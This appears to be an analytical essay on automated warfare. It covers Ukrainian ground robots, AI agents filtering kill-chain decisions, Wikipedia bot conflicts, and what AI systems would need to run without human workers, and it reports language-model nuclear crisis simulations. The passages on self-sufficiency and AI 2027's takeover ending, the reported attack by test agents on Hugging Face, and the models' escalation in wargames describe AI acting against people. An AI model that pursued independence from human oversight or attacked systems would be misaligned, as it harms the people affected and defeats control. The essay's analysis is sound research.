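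Axe puts the failure in context by noting that some of the robots cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars and that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine would receive 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026. That is about 137 a day. Smaller robot attacks seem to have gone better during Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in which heavy drones carried armed robots over the front and dropped them beside or behind Russian positions. The corps commander says the operation recovered 277 square kilometres, but infantry also fought in it, so that figure doesn't measure what the robots could have done alone.

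### The people behind the robots

The attack by the 28 robots set ground robots against aerial drones, but people with screens and controllers were probably steering most of these machines. The pilots in the Kupiansk attack sat in a city far from the front. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes Zinkevych's unit working in a command centre. The operators fired a robot's machine gun at a line of trees while they talked to each other over Discord, a chat service.

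Each robot depends on several kinds of human work. Mechanics assemble and repair it in workshops near the front. The driver's camera sits close to the ground, so a second crew often flies a reconnaissance drone to show the driver what lies ahead. People also maintain the communication links and change the batteries. Deccan Herald reports that when robots clear a trench, soldiers must move in to hold it, or at least to replace batteries.

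Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, doubts that ground robots can hold territory. He told Kottasová and colleagues that using them for this would be like sending tanks without infantry. Robots also get stuck on obstacles and can't search a building or a trench as infantry can. But Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, says infantry now do only 10% of the tasks they did before drones became widespread. His corps wanted robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will not need a third fewer people overall, because some of the troops replaced will become drivers and mechanics.

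Almost all the ground robots in the reports are remotely piloted, although journalists and politicians often call them "automated". Scharre said in October 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were also remotely piloted, and that they didn't cooperate with each other in any real sense. Noone (2026) writes in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that both sides increasingly use fully autonomous aerial drones, but doesn't say what share of drones are autonomous. On the ground, even the best machine vision still has trouble with the churned-up mud between the armies.

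Unreliable communications are a strong reason to give robots more autonomy. Russian jamming can disrupt radio and satellite links. The satellite service Starlink is harder to block, but the American company that owns it can restrict its use, and in February 2026 the company cut off the Russian army's use of its terminals. A robot can trail a fibre-optic cable instead, but the cable catches on trees and rocks and breaks. Ukrainian units therefore put several control systems on each robot. A robot that could find its own way and choose its own targets would need none of these systems during an attack. Tollast expects the Ukrainians to solve this problem eventually.

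Zinkevych wants many more robots but says that a person must always make the final decision, because software might malfunction or mistake a friend for an enemy. The war in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that machines can do some of an infantryman's most dangerous work, but much weaker evidence that people will let them make the decisions.

### Approval without a real decision

People could also lose control while still approving every strike. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how this might happen in command centres that use AI agents built on language models. These agents could combine reports from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture of the battle. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that a commander's judgement would then have little effect on the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking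 it.

In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to point where, which reports to trust, and when it has enough evidence. It might identify one truck as the likely one because three cameras picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes. If the commander then approves an attack on a different truck, she makes the final decision, but the agent has chosen what information she sees. She would have to redo hours of its work to find out what it left out.

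Part of this problem is old, because staff officers also filter information for commanders. But a commander can question human staff and knows roughly how they think and where they tend to go wrong. An agent works through far more data than anyone can check and may change its own plan along the way. Davidovic believes that armies could justifiably use some AI agents, but not agents of this kind in decisions to kill, at least for the foreseeable future.

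It is unclear how far this has gone. Davidovic illustrates the task with Lattice, battle-management software made by the American company Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that it runs on language-model agents. The US defence department plans to use such agents, and its AI strategy of January 2026 mentions them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic's argument is about how these systems would affect human judgement, and she doesn't offer an experiment that measures the effect. If she is right, though, a rule that a person must approve each attack would protect human control less than it seems to.

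### Conflict inside computer networks

A conflict between programs needs no infantry, ammunition or fuel trucks. Scharre therefore expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, where software already operates at machine speed. Some malicious programs copy themselves from computer to computer and take over the machines' processing power. Until now, it has mostly been people who adapted these programs to new defenses. Security experts fighting Conficker, which infected computers around the world from 2008, faced a series of new versions, each written by a person. Scharre worries about a program that could rewrite itself to get past the defenders.

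Programs can also interfere with each other for years without anyone intending it. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues studied the bots that fix spelling, links and similar details on Wikipedia. They counted how often editors, both bot and human, undid each other's changes in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, an average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the ten years, while an average human editor undid other people's edits three times. Some pairs of bots kept reversing each other because their owners had given them slightly different rules.

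Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker disputed this interpretation later that year, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They examined what the bots had changed and found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For instance, one bot might add a correct link, and another might replace it years later because a person had renamed the page. Bots also make many more edits than people, so they have more chances to undo something. A small share of the cases did look like real conflict.

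Wikipedia's bots are a modest but useful example. They had no goals beyond their instructions and caused little harm, but they could keep reversing each other's edits for a long time without any person taking part. People removed much of the cause in 2013, when Wikipedia began keeping the links between its language editions in a central database. This left many of the bots with nothing to edit.

More capable systems can do much more damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the real computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not a rival AI system defending itself, and nobody has yet seen a serious fight between two such systems in the wild. Such a fight might need very few people while it lasted, but people would still supply the machines' power and could disconnect them if they noticed the fight in time.

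### What machines would need to sustain themselves

An army of robots could fight without soldiers but still depend on thousands of workers. AI systems are self-sufficient if they can keep their power, chips and machines running without human labour. How self-sufficient they need to be depends on how long the conflict lasts. The times in the table are rough guesses for a system that suddenly loses all its workers.

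| What the system needs | Who provides it now | When its absence would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid operators, fuel suppliers and repair crews | Hours or days |
| Data-centre upkeep | Technicians who replace parts and maintain the cooling | Weeks or months |
| Robots and spare parts | Miners, factory workers and mechanics | Days in heavy fighting, otherwise months |
| New chips | Engineers in a few advanced factories, with suppliers in many countries | Years |

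Electricity is the most urgent need. Solar panels can run unattended for a while, but large data centres also need power at night. A storm or an enemy can also bring down a power line, which a person or machine then has to repair. Rival AI systems would probably attack each other's power supplies early, so they would need more repairs in a war than in peacetime.

Data centre hardware also fails often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of a language model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused roughly three-quarters of these interruptions. Software handled nearly all the interruptions by itself, and staff had to intervene in a major way only three times. This is some evidence that an AI system could do without people, but the software only moved work away from faulty machines.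 Technicians still had to replace the broken parts, and without them the stock of working chips would have shrunk.

An AI system's stock of working chips might shrink slowly enough for it to fight a short war. Suppose a system has 100,000 chips and loses 10% of those remaining each year. After five years it would still have about 59,000. It could fight for years without a chip factory, provided it kept the power and cooling running and its rival didn't bomb the data center.

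Continuing to replace chips without people would be far harder. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. Each machine contains many thousands of parts from suppliers around the world, and chip factories also need very pure chemicals, water and gases. An AI system would have to run that whole supply chain with robots or develop a simpler one. It might use slower chips that are easier to make, but even those require mines, refineries and precise tools.

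Finally, robots would have to build and repair other robots, including the ones that work in mines and power stations. Today's factory robots weld and lift well when every part arrives in the same position. They do much worse at tasks like finding a loose cable behind a rack or freeing a rusted bolt. In Ukraine, where a ground robot may last only a day, human mechanics still repair the robots.

### When machines could manage without people

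Forecasts of when AI systems could sustain themselves without people differ by decades. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) gives one of the earliest dates. In one of the scenario's two endings, superintelligent systems direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories. By 2030, this robot economy is large enough that the systems no longer need people, and they kill nearly everyone. The scenario describes one way events could go, and it assumes that AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then solves most of the problems in robotics very quickly.

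In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect AI to begin by directing human workers, whom robots would later replace. Human workers would therefore remain important during the first stage, even if AI systems made all the plans. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that once AI can do all the thinking, robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. They expect the process to speed up as technology improves.

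The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more sceptical about robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are training humanoid robots largely on videos, which contain no information about touch. People rely on touch constantly, for example to feel whether a screw has caught its thread. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in practical use would still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036. If he is right, a self-sufficient AI system before then would need factories and data centres that clumsy-handed robots could maintain.

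Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to adopt new methods and have to learn from mistakes in the real world. An AI system at war could ignore many of the laws and habits that slow companies down. It couldn't skip learning from mistakes as easily, since a new mine or chip factory has to work in practice, and failures there cause months of delay.

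Much of the disagreement is about whether very capable AI would quickly fix what robots are bad at. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think millions of fast, expert AI researchers could do this, while Brooks thinks the missing data and hardware will take many years. Nobody has tested this, because no AI system has run even one large factory, including its power and supplies, without human workers. Partial independence would probably come before full independence. A system could have enough chips, robots and stored parts to fight for a few months long before it could replace them all. It would then have to win before they ran out, or keep the human workers on its side.

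## Whether risk to human lives restrains the decision to fight

An army that sends robots instead of soldiers saves lives in that battle, but it might also fight more battles, because a leader who risks only machines has one less reason to keep the peace. A government may also find it easier to overlook the loss of a machine than the death of a soldier. Robots could therefore make conflicts start more easily while keeping many of them from escalating into larger wars, and evidence about one of these effects doesn't settle whether the other occurs.

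### The case that exposed soldiers hold leaders back

Immanuel Kant gave the argument its classic form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). If a war needs the citizens' consent, he wrote, they will hesitate, because they will have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who owns the state, he argued, can go to war for trivial reasons because he gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces.

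Robots would lift only some of these burdens from citizens. Taxpayers would still pay for the machines, and an enemy could still bomb their cities. Kant's argument therefore predicts more wars only to the extent that citizens hesitated because they or their children might have to fight. Some evidence suggests that this risk reduces support for war. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a hypothetical war if it involved conscription.

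The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a different problem in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), three years after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. In Kahn's view, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because each side puts the other at risk. When one side takes no risk, this justification fails and war becomes more like policing. Police officers work under stricter rules about whom they may hurt, so Kahn thought riskless warfare would also need different rules, as well as different institutions to control the decision to use force. His argument is mainly about who may kill whom, and it doesn't show that riskless wars would be more common. It also has less force when both armies consist of machines that destroy only each other, because no one is killed.

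The UN investigator Christof Heyns warned in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that autonomous weapons might lower the threshold for going to war. If a country no longer lost soldiers in its wars, its public might gradually lose interest and leave the decision to the government as a financial or diplomatic matter. Heyns also thought that people who defend armed robots by comparing them with sending troops often present a false choice, because if voters wouldn't support an invasion, the alternative to a robot attack may be no attack.

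Body armour and field hospitals also make war less deadly for the side that has them, and hardly anyone wants to abolish them. Heyns's worry is therefore a better reason to look for other restraints on leaders than to put soldiers back in danger. It is also hard to tell from history how much the greater safety of soldiers has contributed to any rise in the use of force. In *The "New Warfare" and the New American Calculus of War* (2002), Carl Conetta argued that the United States had become readier to use force since the Cold War. American leaders had safer ways to attack, but Conetta attributed much of the change to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had left them without an equal opponent.

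In 1981, the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher proposed a way to make a leader face a death directly. The government would put the American nuclear codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart, instead of in a briefcase. The volunteer would accompany the president, carrying a butcher's knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands before he could launch the missiles. Fisher wrote that his friends at the Pentagon thought this was terrible, because it might distort the president's judgement and he might never push the button.

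One more death would hardly matter in a calculation that already included millions. If Fisher's friends were right that having to cause this death could stop a launch, a leader's restraint must depend on how vividly he experiences a death as well as on how many people die. Robots could then weaken restraint even in wars that killed just as many people, because the leader's own soldiers would not be there to witness the killing or come home in coffins. A serious drawback of Fisher's proposal, though, is that an enemy who doubted that the president could go through with the killing would have less reason to fear retaliation.

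### How cheaper fighting can rule out a deal

In Fearon's bargaining model, the costs of war create room for a peaceful settlement. Suppose A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.70, while B puts A's chance at 0.60. If fighting would cost each side 0.10 of the value of what they are fighting over, A accepts any share of at least 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and B concedes up to 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. They can settle on any share for A in that range.

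Now suppose both sides replace most of their soldiers with machines, and each side's losses from fighting fall to 0.02. A wants at least 0.68, and B will concede at most 0.62, so no deal satisfies both. Neither side has become more hostile, and they disagree about A's chances as much as before.

| Cost to A | Cost to B | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
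| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Only at 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.62 | None |

A deal exists only if the two sides' losses from fighting add up to at least 0.10, the gap between their estimates. If only A automates, peace is still possible, but B has to give up at least 0.68 instead of 0.60, so A could gain from its robots without using them.

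When fighting would cause only small losses, how often a deal is impossible depends on how much rivals usually disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the gap between their estimates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.25. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be 0.20, no deal exists in 20% of disputes. If those losses would be 0.04, no deal exists in 84%. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show the effect could be large.

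Removing the risk to human lives could also have a much smaller effect on the decision to fight, because deaths are only one of the harms of war. A long war between robot armies could ruin both sides' economies, so the side with more to lose from bombed ports and power stations might be as cautious as before. New weapons could also change each side's estimate of how a war would go. Neither side would have much experience of fighting with them, so both might be overconfident, or both might be unsure enough to avoid fighting.

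### Why losing machines could keep conflicts small

The calculation covers only the decision to start a war. Once fighting has begun, deaths can push leaders to fight harder, because people angered by the deaths take bigger risks to punish those responsible. Losing a drone is less likely to have this effect, since it leaves no grieving family and the government that owned it may not even have to admit the loss.

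Deaths can also make a war harder to stop. A leader who accepts a poor compromise after losing thousands of soldiers has to explain what they died for. In "Don't Let Them Die in Vain" (2009), a survey experiment about the war in Iraq, William Boettcher and Michael Cobb tested the appeal to keep fighting so that the dead would not have died for nothing. It made Americans who thought the invasion was right more willing to accept further losses, but made those who thought it was wrong less willing.

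Leaders can respond to deaths among their troops by sending more forces and planning a withdrawal at the same time. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. Within days, President Clinton sent reinforcements and promised to bring nearly all American troops home by the end of March. Casualty aversion, the reluctance to accept deaths on one's own side, first enlarged the force and then shortened the intervention.

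Robots could make violent incidents more common but less likely to grow into large wars, so the number of large wars could rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger. Suppose two rivals with crewed aircraft have 10 violent incidents in a decade and 30% of them grow into wars, which makes three wars. If drones raised the number of incidents to 40 but only 5% grew into wars, there would be two. If 10% did, there would be four.

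### What surveys and wargames have found

The evidence on starting a conflict comes mostly from surveys. In survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke described hypothetical military operations to samples of Americans and varied whether the attack would put American personnel at risk. Respondents were more willing to support an operation with drones, but drones did not always increase support, and the purpose of the operation also mattered.

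These answers give some support to Kant and Heyns. But survey respondents don't face the consequences of approving an imaginary war, and a president has to consider more than public opinion. The drone campaigns that Americans know best were also against armed groups that couldn't retaliate in kind, and people might be less comfortable with sending drones against China.

The most useful evidence on escalation comes from a set of experiments by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly split them into seven teams, each playing American military planners. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane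 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

| What the team planned or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military mission to recover remains or wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
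| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The players who had lost a drone joked about it. One wanted to send Katunia a bill, and another said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to prevent further attacks, and proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. The players who had lost a crew talked about bringing the bodies home, and an army colonel said the gloves were off. But they chose targets where they expected few deaths. Players in both groups often worried about looking weak, so that worry doesn't seem to depend much on whether anybody has died.

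If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams that chose strikes would be exactly the three with crewed planes is 1 in 35. That is fairly strong evidence of some effect, but seven games are too few to estimate its size well. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose a response to a similar incident on a scale from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anyone dies.

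The comparison has other weaknesses. A Predator costs about $4 million and the crewed plane about $17 million, so the drone teams had also lost less money, although the players who had lost the plane never mentioned its price. All the players were American, and Katunia was not a great power. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has few.

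Lin-Greenberg's other results suggest that restraint after losing a drone makes attacks more tempting. In a separate wargame, he found that players were readier to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. In the abstract of a 2020 draft of the paper, he wrote that drones make states use force more often but also help limit escalation. In a later book, quoted by Space Daily, he writes that the uses of drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", the series of steps from a minor dispute to all-out war. A new low rung gives leaders an option short of killing people, but it also makes it easier to start escalating.

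Risking lives can also help prevent an attack. Military Times reported on a game in which players could send a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and many asked to send both. Soldiers stationed on an ally's border work in a similar way, since an enemy who attacks them can expect their country to respond, while a response to an attack on robots would be less certain.

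Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, drew a similar lesson from a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had advanced autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) concludes that crewed forces may deter an enemy and reassure an ally better than uncrewed ones. The speed of the autonomous systems also caused unintended escalation in the game. This was a single game with no version to compare it with, so it can suggest what might happen but not how likely it is. The report recommends wargaming more scenarios.

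*Algorithmic Stability* reports a larger exercise, a randomised set of crisis games run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The games varied how much AI a rival great power used. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military force in much the same way each time. The games didn't vary whether soldiers' lives were at risk, so they don't contradict Lin-Greenberg, but they do suggest that people in a crisis may care less about how advanced the enemy's AI is than about who has died.

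### The drone that Iran shot down

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets, then called off the attack. He said a general had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

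Trump also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in the aircraft. The World (2022) treats the incident as a case in which the absence of a crew prevented a wider war, and Trump's words support this. But he was weighing Iranian lives as well. If the planned strike had threatened only empty missile launchers, he might have gone ahead even though the aircraft had no crew. He had also promised for years to keep the United States out of new wars in the Middle East.

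Risk to human lives may also have affected how the crisis began. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American plane with about 35 people on board had been flying near the drone and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. Trump said this had been wise. If the commander was telling the truth, the drone was a safer target for Iran because it had no crew, and perhaps the only target Iran was willing to attack. The lack of a crew, which kept the crisis small, may therefore also have caused it.

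Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran and bombed its bases, and the militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. NBC News reported that Trump had approved the killing in principle the previous June, on the condition that Iran first caused the death of an American. The contractor's death seems to have influenced the decision more than the loss of a $130 million aircraft, although the attack on the embassy also played a part.

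Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits the same pattern. Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But deaths don't always lead to an attack. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. The United States sent a large fleet to the region but never struck back.

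### When the decider has no life to lose

In all these cases, people decided how to respond. In a 2019 essay, *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategist Kenneth Payne imagined instead a machine that could escalate a confrontation and that its owner couldn't stop once it was running. A human enemy would have good reason to fear such a machine and might back down. But if the enemy had switched on a similar machine, no human would be left in control who could be frightened into backing down. Payne thought it was unclear when either machine would give way, though he didn't think they would necessarily fight until everything was destroyed.

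The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* goes further, arguing that people's desire to survive creates an opening for diplomacy, while AI has no instinct for self-preservation. This seems too simple. Fear also makes people attack first, before they can be attacked themselves. And a system without fear may still have something to lose. If an enemy destroys half its data centres, it is less able to achieve its goals, and the bargaining model treats that loss like any other cost of fighting.

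How much a system stands to lose by fighting will vary a great deal. A system with copies of itself in ten countries might be barely affected by losing one, and would then have even less reason to avoid fighting than Kant's monarch. A system with only one data centre has much more to lose, but it has little to gain from settling if it expects its rival to delete it afterwards. Neither system need want revenge, which is one of the main reasons conflicts between people escalate.

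The prospect of human deaths might also restrain an AI system. An obedient system could, in principle, value soldiers' lives as its owners asked it to, or more than an ambitious politician would. A misaligned system might count dead people only as lost workers, or not at all. If it also expected its own losses to be small, both costs in the worked example would shrink, even though the war might kill millions.

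### How language models behave in simulated crises

There has been no war between independent AI systems to study, so researchers have turned to simulations. In one by Rivera and colleagues, language models ran imaginary countries. Another early experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), is one of the few to compare language models with humans, in this case national-security experts responding to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario changed what the models did.

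Payne (2026) reused the title *AI Arms and Influence* for a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The players led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally, the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

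Payne counts 95% of the games as reaching tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons. The true share may be somewhat lower, because he includes games that reached any higher level on his scale, and the scale ranks threats against cities above such strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of simulated accidents. No model made even a symbolic concession in about 650 choices. When one side took a nuclear step, from a warning upwards, the other backed off only 25% of the time.

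GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached the nuclear threshold 17% of the time and lost to every other model. In games with a fixed last turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of them. A system that looks peaceful in one test may therefore be much less so in another. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the plots, which also differed between the two sets of games.

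Some of those scenarios strongly encouraged an attack. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant total annihilation. The scoring also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes weakened both armies, but civilian deaths didn't lower either side's score. The models saw only verbal descriptions of their options, but after each turn they could see how the territorial balance had changed. Their refusal to concede anything may be due as much to the design of this game as to the models themselves.

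A second test from 2026 gave calmer results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for one-off advice instead of having them play a game. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country needed the advice and whether the text stressed threats to its survival. They put each version to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

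In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear strike most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a government that asked the same question twice could easily get two different recommendations.

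These percentages are closer to Payne's than they look. He reports how many games contained at least one nuclear strike or a graver threat, and an average game had about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a strike, almost half the games would include one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the rivalry and the plots. Real crises also involve many successive decisions, so even a rare recommendation to strike could matter if leaders consulted such a system every few hours.

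Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped Kennedy and Khrushchev to step back in 1962. His experiment doesn't test this. It had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. The models also played human presidents or premiers, each with a biography and a reputation to protect, rather than machines. They escalated even though these fictional leaders had lives to lose, and in one scenario defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership.

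These games also don't test how easily a conflict starts. In Payne's scenarios, the confrontation has already begun on the first turn, and the instructions describe backing down as a disaster. His results therefore concern how far two models escalate a crisis they are already in. Jensen and colleagues included some earlier choices, such as whether to build nuclear weapons or join an arms-control agreement, but those choices don't show whether a model would start a war.

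It is also unclear what the models' answers mean, because language models are trained on many histories, strategy books and thrillers, and may be continuing the kind of story they were given. Payne argues that the models' stated reasoning affects their choices, partly because they have to write it down first, but he admits that the link is uncertain. He also used only 21 games and expected newer models, which might behave differently, to replace these soon.

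Neither experiment varied whether people on the model's own side had died. Researchers could give language models Lin-Greenberg's scenario, with and without a crew in the aircraft, to see whether the models, like people, retaliate less for the loss of a drone. If they did, they would have picked up the habit from human writing. The result still wouldn't show what a system would do if it had goals of its own, real weapons and its own data centres to lose.

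## Where the harm falls when machines fight machines

If officers see the loss of a drone as minor, two rivals might go further and let their machines settle a dispute while people stay out of range. Ancient armies tried something similar with champions. Herodotus writes that in about 546 BC, Sparta and Argos agreed to settle the ownership of a border district with a fight between 300 men from each side, and sent their main armies home. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to report a victory, while the Spartan stayed and stripped the enemy dead. Both cities claimed to have won, so their full armies fought anyway, and many more men died.

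Parts of the story may be legend, but a contest between champions, human or mechanical, settles a dispute only if the losing side accepts the result.

### The case for sending machines

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that a commander who orders a justified mission must not expose soldiers to deadly risks that don't help achieve its aim. This is why armies send robots to defuse bombs. Strawser thinks it is also wrong to send a crewed aircraft when a remotely piloted one can do the job as well, provided the cause is just and the remote aircraft is no worse at sparing civilians. But he rejected weapons that decide by themselves to kill, so his argument doesn't support handing a war over to AI systems.

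The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could get him killed. A robot can hold fire until it has identified the target, and it doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, not ideal ones. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to mistreating noncombatants or their property. But Arkin was describing a research goal, and he had no robot that could behave this well in a real war.

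*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, cites a survey Arkin helped run in which more than half the participants thought it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life. Arkin cautioned that the sample was too small to measure public opinion precisely.

Strawser and Arkin compare ways of fighting the same battle, and neither promises a war without victims. But if both armies consist of machines, the best case is that they destroy each other at sea or in a desert and the losing side makes a deal. Fearon's bargaining model gives some reason to expect such a deal. Suppose side A puts its chance of winning at 0.70 and side B puts A's chance at 0.60. A battle that wrecks most of A's robots might bring both estimates down to about 0.30, ending the kind of disagreement that can prevent a deal.

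This seems most likely if nobody lives near the prize. The winner of a robot battle over an uninhabited reef, a satellite orbit or a patch of seabed can simply take it.

### Why the losing side may not give in

Most wars are fought over something that people hold or live in, and a government whose robots have been destroyed can still refuse to give that up. It still has factories that can build more robots, and citizens who may fight without them. The winner has to occupy the country or hurt it until the government gives way. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from using the power to hurt to make an opponent give it up.

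A government that surrenders after losing only machines probably does so because it fears what the enemy's machines could do to its people next. That threat helps make even a bloodless robot battle decisive. If the government doesn't believe the threat, or cares more about what it is fighting for than about its citizens, the winner may carry it out.

The winner can attack several kinds of target. Killing operators stops remotely piloted machines, and both armies in Ukraine already hunt each other's drone pilots. Bombing factories prevents the enemy from replacing its losses. Attacks on the power supply can both slow arms production and make life miserable for the population.

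Armies may also attack these targets long before the enemy runs out of machines. Russia struck Kyiv's three main power plants on the night of 13 October 2026, and Ukrainian authorities said 600,000 people temporarily lost electricity, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: civilian casualty toll in Ukraine remains at record high* (2026). Ukraine still had plenty of drones at the time. The UN human rights office has concluded that similar attacks during the previous winter likely violated the laws of war. Ukrainian forces have also attacked electricity infrastructure in Russian-occupied territory, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

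### Whether the burden shifts to civilians

Human Rights Watch predicted in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would shift the burden of war from soldiers to civilians. It shared Heyns's worry that leaders would go to war more readily, and added that they might discount or ignore the lives of enemy civilians. It also expected killing to become easier. A soldier facing a child with a gun might remember his own children and hold his fire, even if the law allowed him to shoot. Soldiers also sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, a refusal that a dictator with an army of robots would not have to worry about.

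A greater "burden" on civilians can mean that they make up a larger share of the deaths or that more of them die. Suppose a war would kill 900 soldiers and 300 civilians, but robots take over most of the fighting and only 100 soldiers die. The civilians' share of the deaths rises from 25% to 75%, although the number of civilian deaths stays the same. A larger share alone is hardly an objection to robots. The more serious claim is that more civilians would die, either because there would be more wars or because each war would be worse for them.

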